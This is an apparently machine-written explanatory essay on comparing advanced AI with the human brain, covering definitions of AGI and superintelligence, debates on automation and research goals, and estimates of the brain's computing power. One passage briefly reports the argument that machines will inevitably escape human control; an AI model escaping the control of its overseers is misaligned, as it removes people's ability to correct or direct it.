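# Comparing Advanced AI with the Human Brain, and What the Comparison Does in Arguments about Risk

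## Where the comparison with the human brain comes from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that takes thought when people do it. Its researchers have compared machines with human beings from the start, because nothing else we know of proves theorems, runs companies and learns a trade. Some writers compare the machine with the brain as a physical organ, while others compare it with what people can do, with little regard for how either does it. The best-known name for a machine that would match people across the full range of human abilities is artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

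Many people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe also use the comparison. They reason from a point at which machines equal human beings and ask what happens after it. Whether such a point exists, and whether their reasoning needs it, depends on exactly what is being compared. This section starts with the first known definition of AGI because it mentions the brain explicitly and conflates several comparisons.

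### Gubrud's definition of 1997

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Most of the paper concerns "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. A section near the end covers AI, which Gubrud says could cause the same troubles with or without assemblers. He defines advanced AGI as AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

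People quoting this sentence sometimes leave out the words "industrial or military". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes it in a history of the term but prints "any phase of operations" without marking the omission. The slip is small, but it hides what kind of paper the definition came from.

Gubrud's sentence contains three tests, which can be called capacity, cognition and function, and a machine must pass all of them. Capacity is how complex and fast the machine is compared with a brain. An engineer could in principle settle that by counting parts and timing signals, before the machine had done anything useful. Cognition is whether the machine can acquire general knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Function is whether a manager or military commander could use the machine wherever they now need a person.

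A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather may outdo the brain in raw speed but have no general knowledge to reason with. The first version of ChatGPT could discuss contract law, cookery and the Thirty Years' War, and draw inferences about each, but it could not have run a mine unsupervised. A factory full of simple controllers, each good at a single job, might need no human workers, though none of the controllers has general knowledge or comes close to the brain's complexity.

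Gubrud defines these systems almost entirely by what they can do. He writes that they may copy the brain's design but need not, and that they need not be conscious or have any other ability their job does not require. They must be able to replace human brains in work such as managing a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. Although he put the brain into the definition of AGI, he doubts that machines will ever be equal to people. He thinks they will more likely resemble us only roughly and develop through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

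Gubrud expected computers to surpass the human brain for practical reasons. A computer that reasoned as well as a person would also work without breaks or fatigue and have direct access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners could copy it without the twenty years it takes to educate somebody. His case that such computers will arrive at all is much weaker. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's extrapolation that computers will overtake brains, per unit of cost, within a few decades. That is a forecast about capacity, and Gubrud gives very little argument for how it leads to the replacement of brains in industry and war.

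Much of the later dispute is about steps like that one, from one test to another. Capacity raises the questions of how brains and computers compare in size and speed, and whether the existence of brains proves that a machine could do what they do. Cognition raises the questions of whether AI researchers are trying to reproduce human thinking, whether human thinking is as general as the term AGI implies, and whether "human level" marks a usable point on any scale. Any danger comes from function, because machines help or harm people through what they can do. Anyone weighing an argument about catastrophe should therefore ask whether it depends on the comparison with the brain, or only on a machine being able to do certain jobs. People also state beliefs and write contracts and laws in these terms, so the choice of words may itself have effects.

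### War between states

Gubrud thought advanced AI was very dangerous, but his paper focuses on the danger from governments. He writes in the abstract that automated military production would make a confrontation between "rough equals" unstable.

For example, if assemblers could copy themselves and double in number about every fifteen minutes, a state that started fifteen minutes late would have about half its rival's forces. Once copying began, a state might use up its supplies of matter and energy, and so finish its build-up, in as little as a day. No government could safely wait to see what its neighbour was doing. Each would feel pressure to begin arming first, and a state that found itself ahead would have reason to attack before its rival caught up.

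AI brings on a similar race by replacing people. Gubrud observes that people limit the scale of arms production and war today. However much they hate the enemy, they get tired, make mistakes and go home to rest, and they resist being herded into senseless wars. Once AI replaces them, the whole apparatus "can be ordered into action without delay or resistance". Gubrud adds that a fully automated production system can by definition reproduce itself, though more slowly than assemblers would. AI could therefore set off the race even if assemblers never worked, and the two arriving together would be about the worst case.

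The machines in this story cause trouble by doing what their owners tell them, because human reluctance and fatigue had limited what owners could do.

Gubrud also discusses Vernor Vinge's 1993 idea of a "technological singularity", in which AI systems help improve themselves until they pass beyond human understanding, and he reports the argument that machines will inevitably escape human control. He grants that this is frightening, but he finds it more frightening to imagine a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself", with humanity in the crossfire. His remedies are therefore tasks for governments and don't concern the design of the machines. They are arms-control treaties, a ban on weapons in orbit, nuclear disarmament and eventually an integrated system of international security.

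This argument hardly depends on the comparison with the brain. A machine that could run a war economy would start the race whether or not it rivalled the brain in complexity. The argument does assume that the rivals are roughly level with one another. Gubrud defends that assumption for assemblers, arguing that each year of lead would be very expensive to buy and that competitors would soon catch up. He does not defend it separately for AI, where it is at least as open to doubt.

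### From Turing's question to the term AGI

The comparison between machines and people is much older than the term. The British mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" but set it aside as too meaningless to deserve discussion. He replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

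Turing saw that the imitation game was unfair to machines. A person pretending to be a computer would fail at once because of slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this a very strong objection, but answered that it need not trouble anybody if a machine could play the game well anyway. Success in the game is therefore good evidence of thinking, while failure is only weak evidence against it.

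Turing was less interested in the brain as an organ. He thought it a very superficial similarity that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity, though people often pointed it out. Charles Babbage had designed an entirely mechanical computer, and chemistry matters at least as much as electricity in the nerves. Turing thought anyone who wanted real similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function". His hope for the future, that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", was also about performance.

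The field took the name "artificial intelligence" a few years later, from the proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. By the 1990s, much of the field had narrowed its focus to programs that did one thing well. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, became the symbol of that work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal.

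One of them was Ben Goertzel, who around 2002 was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on broadly capable AI. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the working title was "Real AI", which seemed likely to annoy people. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that narrow AI is real AI too. So he emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name but found nothing better. He learned only some years later that Gubrud had used the term first.

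Accounts of the coinage differ. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) dates it to 2002 and credits it jointly to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss, another contributor to the book. The phrase was certainly in use by August 2002, when Voss published *Essentials of general intelligence* (2002), a chapter from a then-forthcoming volume called *Real AI*, whose subtitle included "Artificial General Intelligence".

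Goertzel avoided "strong AI", the nearest existing term, because it implied that all other AI, including Deep Blue, was weak, and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General", by contrast, recalled the g factor, the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure. He acknowledged the word's drawbacks, including that no real intelligence will ever be totally general.

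The book that resulted, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, defines an AGI without mentioning the brain or human beings. As Burnell and colleagues quote the definition, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". This definition drops capacity and the idea of replacing people at work, and what remains is close to Gubrud's test of cognition.

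The definition of superintelligence brought people back into the comparison, as a standard to exceed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first drafted in 1997, Bostrom (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with other people to making scientific discoveries and judging wisely. The definition leaves open whether the intellect has any experiences and what it is made of, so networked computers or cultured brain tissue could qualify. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, however much they achieve together, because they are not intellects and do badly at many things a single brain does easily, such as holding a conversation in real time. Bostrom then returns to capacity, estimating the brain's processing power to predict when computers will match it.

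### Human-like, human-level, general and superintelligent

Writers now rely mainly on four terms for this comparison, and often use one in place of another. Two of them are "human-like" and "human-level". Human-like AI thinks by processes similar to those of people, however well it performs. Human-level AI performs about as well as people, by whatever processes. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that the two are logically independent. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, played at the level of the best human player by examining millions of positions a second, which no human player does. A program that copied a beginner's reasoning, including the mistakes, would be human-like but play badly.

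Deep Blue also shows that human-level performance does not require generality, since it could do nothing except play chess. AGI most commonly means AI that is competent across roughly the whole range of human cognitive tasks, but definitions differ widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) gathers definitions in a table, including François Chollet's, which stresses acquiring new skills efficiently, and a test from the engineer Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must walk into a stranger's house and make coffee.

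The first ChatGPT was general, in that it would attempt almost any task that could be put into words, but it did many of them poorly. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI", reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), classes it as "emerging" AGI, meaning equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. On the same scale, Deep Blue is a narrow system but at least as good as 99 per cent of skilled adults at chess. ChatGPT's generality also differed from a human's. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, whereas language models have no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities.

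Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that is much better than the best people in practically every field. A pocket calculator's performance at arithmetic is superhuman, since it beats every human, but it isn't a superintelligence because arithmetic is its only field. (On the DeepMind scale, calculator software counts as "No AI".) An intellect that equalled a competent adult at everything would be general and human-level, but it wouldn't be a superintelligence either, because it would not be much better than the best people at anything.

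The distinction between AGI and superintelligence is the one most likely to be lost in current usage. In September 2026, the month OpenAI suggested that AGI might have arrived, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, or something about consciousness or a soul. Goertzel and Pennachin's definition required none of these. A machine could meet it and still do worse than most people at most things.

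## Whether AI research aims to replace human thinking

Admirers and critics both describe AI research as an attempt to replace human thinking. They may mean that researchers are trying to reproduce the way people think (human-like AI), to match what people can do by thinking (human-level AI), or to displace people from their work. Displacement doesn't require either kind of AI, since a publisher can replace its translators with a program that is worse but nearly free. Nor does either kind guarantee displacement. A court can go on hiring sworn interpreters long after a machine has become better than them.

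The answer also depends on whose aims we mean. Professors, company founders and engineers who improve fraud detection all do AI research, and they do not all want the same thing.

### Reproducing how people think

The best evidence that AI began as an attempt to copy human thought is the field's founding document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It proposed that ten men spend two months studying the subject in the summer of 1956, starting from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it.

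Simulating a feature of intelligence could mean going through the same steps as a person or only reaching the same results, and the four proposers did not choose between them. Some of their topics concerned how minds work. They wanted to know how hypothetical neurons could form concepts, and they guessed that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by including some controlled randomness. But they also wanted a theory of how much calculation a problem requires, which isn't specific to people. They hoped machines would solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", which is a goal about results, though the proposal does not mention employment. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the four, had both tried to get machines to do tasks that only people could do and simulated networks of nerve cells to test theories in neurophysiology.

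For some years, reproducing human thought was a serious research programme. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon recorded students talking aloud as they worked on logic problems, then compared the transcripts with the steps taken by their program, the General Problem Solver. A program was judged by how closely its steps matched the students', so one that found the right answer by a route no student would take had failed.

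Most AI researchers now work to other standards. A report on the future of AI research by the field's main scholarly society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), describes how work on machine reasoning came to focus on methods that guarantee a correct answer. People find that kind of reasoning hard, which is a good reason to build machines for it. Engineers check computer hardware designs with SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a long logical formula true, and a solver that reasoned like an engineer would be useless for this.

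Language models are a less clear case because they learn from text that people wrote, and their output often reads like a person's. But their developers mostly judge them by that output and do not require the computation behind it to resemble human thought.

Reproducing human thought was one of AI's founding ambitions, and some researchers still pursue it. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, that the field "is no longer concerned with modeling human cognition". The AAAI panel still lists how computers could better simulate human reasoning among its open questions. In the panel's survey of the field, 80 per cent of those who answered the questions on robots and other embodied systems thought it helpful to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy.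 However, only 31 per cent of respondents answered those questions, and a roboticist can borrow an idea from neuroscience without trying to reproduce a brain.

### Matching what people can do

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, proposed in 2005 to replace Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he wrote that programs must be able to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and that the fraction of jobs they could do would measure progress towards human-level AI. Nilsson's lecture slides list some of the jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. He wanted researchers to pass the test by building general systems that could learn a job by being taught, as people do, rather than thousands of specialised machines.

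The employment test measures how well a machine performs a job, regardless of method. It also doesn't require machines to displace workers, since a machine may be able to do a receptionist's job even in a hotel whose guests prefer a human.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter sets a similar standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's standard because the machine must do better than people, not just do the job acceptably, but looser because it can fail at some jobs. "Highly autonomous" matters most here because it excludes an assistant that needs a person to operate it, however capable it is. The Charter commits OpenAI to trying to build such systems directly, though OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

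One company's charter is poor evidence about researchers in general, and for them the best evidence comes from two surveys. AAAI's had 475 respondents, 67 per cent of them mainly affiliated with universities. Its best-known result is that 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. People sometimes cite this as if it showed that researchers reject AGI as a goal. It shows nothing of the kind. It was a forecast about a method, which respondents made before any of the models of 2026 existed, and a researcher can want AGI badly while believing that it will take new ideas. (Some doubters, such as Yann LeCun, would also change the goal.)

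AAAI also asked about the goal. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of its respondents gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23 per cent to "the direct pursuit of AGI". This is not a very good question, because somebody could want both, in the form of an AGI whose benefits justify its risks. When a survey forces the choice, most people will pick the option with "acceptable" in it. But 70 per cent of respondents to the same survey opposed halting AGI research until researchers have mechanisms to keep it safe, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The 23 per cent are best understood as the quite large minority who would put AGI first even when the alternative is an acceptable level of risk.

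The percentages also need caution because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so a figure on AGI may not describe all 475. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning. Of these, 47 per cent called a focus on human-level reasoning essential and another 42 per cent called it valuable. For reasoning within a particular domain, such as medicine or chip design, the figures were 43 and 50 per cent, so many of the same people evidently want both.

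O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, ran a much larger survey in June and July 2024. They invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies (about 4 per cent). Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 24 per cent disagreed and the rest did neither. The team didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had very different machines in mind. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the first report of the results, lists a "sense of technological inevitability" among the main findings.

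But believing that AGI is inevitable is different from trying to bring it about. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report asking whether AGI should be the goal. Their closest finding is that respondents who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. When asked how governments should change their spending on AI, respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education. A program that spots tumours on scans would serve healthcare without matching people at any other task.

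The sample included scientists and engineers from other fields who apply AI to their own problems. For researchers like these, human performance is often just a convenient benchmark. They may be pleased when a program reads scans better than a radiologist but have no wish to build one that could do the rest of the job.

### Assisting people or displacing them

Some of the most influential people in computing wanted machines to help people think better. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed this in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He had recorded his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent it finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into a form he could compare. He argued that computers could take over that work while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged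 the results.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and argued only that a long and very productive interim would come first, which might last ten years or five hundred. The founding essay of the augmentation tradition is therefore compatible with the belief that machines will one day do the thinking alone.

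Douglas Engelbart had a more ambitious plan for helping people think. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) treats a person, together with their language, tools, methods and training, as a system that engineers could improve as a whole. It describes an imagined architect who designs a building at a screen and immediately sees the consequences of each change. Engelbart's laboratory later built the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext, the linked documents that later made up the web. Most office workers now use products of this tradition every day, which counts against the claim that computing has always aimed to replace people.

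Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, revived the distinction in *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* (2018). He separates "human-imitative AI" from "intelligence augmentation", such as a search engine that extends a person's memory, and from "intelligent infrastructure", the networks of data and devices that support medicine, transport and trade.

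Jordan's main example comes from his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a geneticist told the couple that these raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in twenty. Jordan found that the figure came from a British study conducted a decade earlier on a lower-resolution machine, so the newer machine might be showing spots that the old one would have missed. An artificial doctor that had learned the same statistic would not have helped. The hospital needed a system that tracked where its figures came from and when they applied. Jordan concludes that success at imitating people is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving problems of this kind.

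Jordan is right about the research, but the distinction is less useful for predicting what happens to workers. Suppose a program lets one accountant do the work of three. It assists that accountant, but the other two may lose their jobs. Which effect is larger depends on how much more accounting people buy when it gets cheaper. The program's designer doesn't control that, so a researcher who intends to help people can still displace them.

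Some companies now state that automation is their aim. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list building "an automated AI researcher" as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. AI already does part of this work, and they write that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. But they also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people would keep the job of "deciding what is worth doing".

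These statements are consistent, but only because the second is such a small concession. A company could automate nearly all paid work and still leave people to decide what they want done. People make such decisions as owners or citizens, and it is not obvious that anyone would pay a billion people to make them.

OpenAI's tone has changed since 2018. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but leaves out the definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at work. He writes instead about empowering everyone to achieve their goals. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets the principles as a shift of emphasis away from AGI. But the company was still interested in automation, since the plan for an automated researcher appeared six weeks later.

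The start-up Mechanize launched in 2025 with the declared goal of automating all work. Its founders described their potential market as the wages of everyone on Earth, about $60 trillion a year.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that trying to build machines that match people is a mistake, even if they work as intended. He calls such machines "human-like", but he is concerned with their abilities rather than how they work.

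He begins by distinguishing substitutes from complements. A machine is a substitute if it does what a worker already does, and a complement if it lets the worker do something new, which makes the worker's time more valuable.

Brynjolfsson then argues that substitution has a limited upside. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the day, from herding to making pots, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pots, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the growth in living standards since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before.

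If machines can do everything workers do, employers no longer need the workers, wages fall, and income goes to whoever owns the machines. Workers also lose bargaining power, because they can no longer withhold anything employers need. Brynjolfsson argues that political influence follows economic influence, so the losers end up unable to vote or negotiate their way to a better deal, which is why he calls it a trap. An ordinary recession also hurts workers but leaves them with the means to recover.

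Finally, Brynjolfsson argues that the people who could avoid the trap have reasons not to. For researchers, human performance is a clear target. Managers find it easier to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the whole process around what the two could do together. And the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. He wants governments to remove the bias towards automation, starting with taxes, but he doesn't want less AI.

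The step from lost wages to lost political power seems to me the weakest. Retired people don't work for wages either, yet politicians in most democracies are very wary of upsetting them. Brynjolfsson would need to show why voters who had lost their jobs would have so much less power than retired voters.

The Greek example has a different problem because it depends on the inventor's machines doing only jobs that already exist. An automated researcher of the kind OpenAI wants would try to invent new things, such as a vaccine. If it succeeded, automation would produce new goods as well as cheaper old ones, and the argument that substitution has a limited upside would fail. But workers could no longer hope that people would still be needed to invent new things, so the argument about who gains would be more worrying than in Brynjolfsson's own version.

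### Whether the field needs a single goal

Brynjolfsson objects to where the goal leads. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to what AGI does to research along the way, whether or not anybody ever builds it. They describe six "traps", all of which they think the pursuit of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of Consensus.** Researchers who use the same term seem to agree on a goal when they mean different things by it.
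- **Supercharging Bad Science.** A vague target is hard to miss. Researchers can call a model's ability to link objects with their visual context "imagination", for example, without checking whether it has much to do with the human faculty.
- **Presuming Value-Neutrality.** Deciding which abilities count as intelligence is partly a moral and political choice, and researchers present it as a technical one.
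- **Goal Lottery.** Goals catch on because of money, fashion or luck. The paper's examples include OpenAI's definition by economic value and the race for top scores on popular benchmarks.
- **Generality Debt.** Developers who promise a tool for everything can put off deciding what it is for, and therefore how to test it.
- **Normalized Exclusion.** The people whom the technology will affect, experts in other disciplines, and researchers without enormous computing budgets have little say in the goal.

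These problems are real, but most of them would remain if people stopped using the term "AGI". Researchers chased benchmark scores in image recognition and translation long before AGI was fashionable. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that the traps predate the goal of AGI and also affect other research, and argue only that the goal makes them worse. They support this with examples, some of them very good, but do not measure whether work aimed at AGI is worse than other AI research. They also grant that they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps.

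They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more people in choosing them. If the field insists on one overarching goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". This goal is even less specific than AGI. It is hard to disagree with, and a laboratory could claim to pursue it while doing almost anything.

Defenders of the AGI goal reply that a shared, ambitious aim has organised much productive work. The Dartmouth proposal set out several research problems that the field still works on. The founders of DeepMind, including Shane Legg, set out in 2010 to build general intelligence and used that goal to recruit people. The company's researchers went on to make AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and two of them received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. A company founded to predict protein shapes would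 probably not have attracted the same people or money.

I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes, but AlphaFold also had a very specific goal. Its makers entered a regular contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so everybody could see how well they had done. RoboCup, the robot football competition, also combines a distant goal with a clear test. Its organisers hope to beat the human world champions by 2050, which is very ambitious, but every match has a score. The AAAI panel credits the competition with new experiments and theories about how groups of robots learn and act in real time. In both cases a distant ambition brought people together, and a narrow test let them measure their progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that AGI cannot serve as such a test, though their opponents are right that it has brought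 people together.

Whether AI research aims to replace human thinking depends on what "replace" means. OpenAI's declared aim is to match human performance across most work, and a substantial minority of researchers elsewhere hope for the same. Mechanize's declared aim is to displace people from all work, while OpenAI wants to automate a large part of research but disavows going further. The available surveys do not show that most AI researchers want AI to match people across most work or to displace them from all of it. Very few researchers are still trying to reproduce the way people think.

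## How brains and computers compare in size, speed and learning

Even researchers who are not trying to copy human thinking use the brain to estimate how powerful a computer they need. The brain does all of a person's mental work, so a computer that performed as many operations per second should be powerful enough to do the same work, if someone could write the software.

Counting parts is not enough to work out how big that computer must be, because a computer's parts are much faster than a brain's. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, or nerve cells, which on average fire about once a second or less. LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, was still the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). It has fewer than 14 million processor cores, but each core goes through more than a billion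 cycles a second. Most people who compare brains with computers therefore use operations per second, where an operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

### Estimates of the brain's computing power

Bostrom made an early estimate in 1997, in the paper that also defined superintelligence. Neurons pass signals to each other across junctions called synapses, and Bostrom multiplied four rough figures:

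10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses per neuron × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations a second, counting each bit as one operation. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the brain's background noise.

Hans Moravec, whose forecast Gubrud had relied on, did not count synapses. In Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it unusually well, and engineers had already written robot-vision programs that did a similar job. He reasoned as follows:

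1. The retina reports on edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
4. Matching the brain therefore takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

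Moravec's estimate is a thousandth of Bostrom's rounded figure. It allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind very efficient programs that would reproduce what a thousand neurons achieve together. Bostrom cautioned that if researchers can learn to write such programs only by first building a whole artificial brain, neuron by neuron, the programs will come too late to help them build it.

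Joe Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts on the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he gave most weight to a method like Bostrom's, which estimates the computing power needed to reproduce the signals that cells send each other. He concluded that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second would plausibly be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that the brain's work requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent.

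Carlsmith and Bostrom differ most over how often neurons fire. Bostrom assumed 100 times a second, while Carlsmith found 0.1 to 1 more plausible. With Carlsmith's rates, Bostrom's formula gives between 2.5 × 10¹⁴ and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is much closer to Moravec's answer. Carlsmith's range extends to 10¹⁷ because he allows up to 100 operations each time a signal crosses a synapse, where Bostrom allowed five, and up to a million operations a second for computing whether each neuron fires. Because the two reach 10¹⁷ from different assumptions, their agreement is weak evidence for that number.

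Estimates that start from one part of the brain vary for other reasons. Moravec's program only detected edges and movement, but a real retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in the light. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. It is also unclear how to scale up from a retina to a brain. Carlsmith found that the multiplier ranges from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one goes by volume, mass, number of neurons, number of synapses or energy use. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at 10¹³, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

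Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computing power from image recognition. A program that classifies pictures about as well as a person, at a person's speed of ten a second, needs about 10¹⁰ operations a second. To scale this up to the whole brain, he had to rely on guesses he calls "very made-up" about what share of the brain does this job and how much better the brain does it than the program.

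| Method | Operations per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Bostrom: signals crossing synapses | 10¹⁷ |
| Moravec: simple model of the retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Carlsmith: signalling between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith: neural network models of the retina, scaled up | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Carlsmith: image recognition, scaled up | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith: most that an ideal conventional computer could do on the brain's energy | 7 × 10²¹ |

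Better measurements would narrow some of these ranges, but part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would surely be enough, but you can't learn the smallest number that would do, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to. Similarly, a program built on different principles from the brain might do the brain's work with far fewer operations.

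### What happened when the hardware arrived

Bostrom turned his estimate into a forecast by assuming that computers would double in speed every twelve to eighteen months. The fastest computer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second between 2004 and 2008, and his own upper estimate between 2015 and 2024.

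Both forecasts came true. IBM's BlueGene/L, at a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, reached 1.37 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, according to the *June 2005* edition of TOP500 (2005), the standard ranking of supercomputers. China's Sunway TaihuLight just missed 10¹⁷ in 2016, and America's Summit passed it in June 2018, with 1.22 × 10¹⁷, according to TOP500 (2018). Bostrom's later dates fit his unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷ better than the rounded one, but his forecast holds for that figure too, since by September 2020 Carlsmith could cite a Japanese machine that performed about 4 × 10¹⁷.

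The abstract of Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicts that the hardware needed to match the human brain will be available in cheap machines in the 2020s. By 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

In late 2005, after IBM had doubled the size of BlueGene/L again, eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that the machine was nearly three times as fast as the average human brain. BlueGene/L ran at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the comparison apparently used Moravec's rough estimate of 10¹⁴ as if it were a measurement. Although BlueGene/L exceeded that estimate, it could not hold a conversation. Bostrom noted in a postscript that year that computers had passed Moravec's figure and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

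This does not refute the estimates, because BlueGene/L may have been fast enough to run a human-level program that nobody knew how to write. Bostrom had never said that hardware would be enough, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half. He had also made a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's wiring and learning methods well enough for engineers to imitate them, which was much too optimistic.

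Bostrom blamed AI's disappointing results in the 1970s and 1980s on hardware, which was then about as powerful as an insect's brain, and argued that this obstacle would soon be gone. Later events count against that explanation, because hardware reached the power he expected on schedule, but AI remained far below human level for years.

Part of the explanation is that training a system, which means adjusting it over a huge number of examples until it performs well, takes much more computing than running it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train. BlueGene/L would have needed 23 years for that at its June 2005 speed, while Summit could in principle have done it in ten days. So even someone with GPT-3's complete design in 2005 could not have built it on the machine that had just "matched" the brain.

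They probably wouldn't have got the machine either. Moravec had asked why anyone would tie up a rare $20 million computer to develop one "ersatz-human" when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

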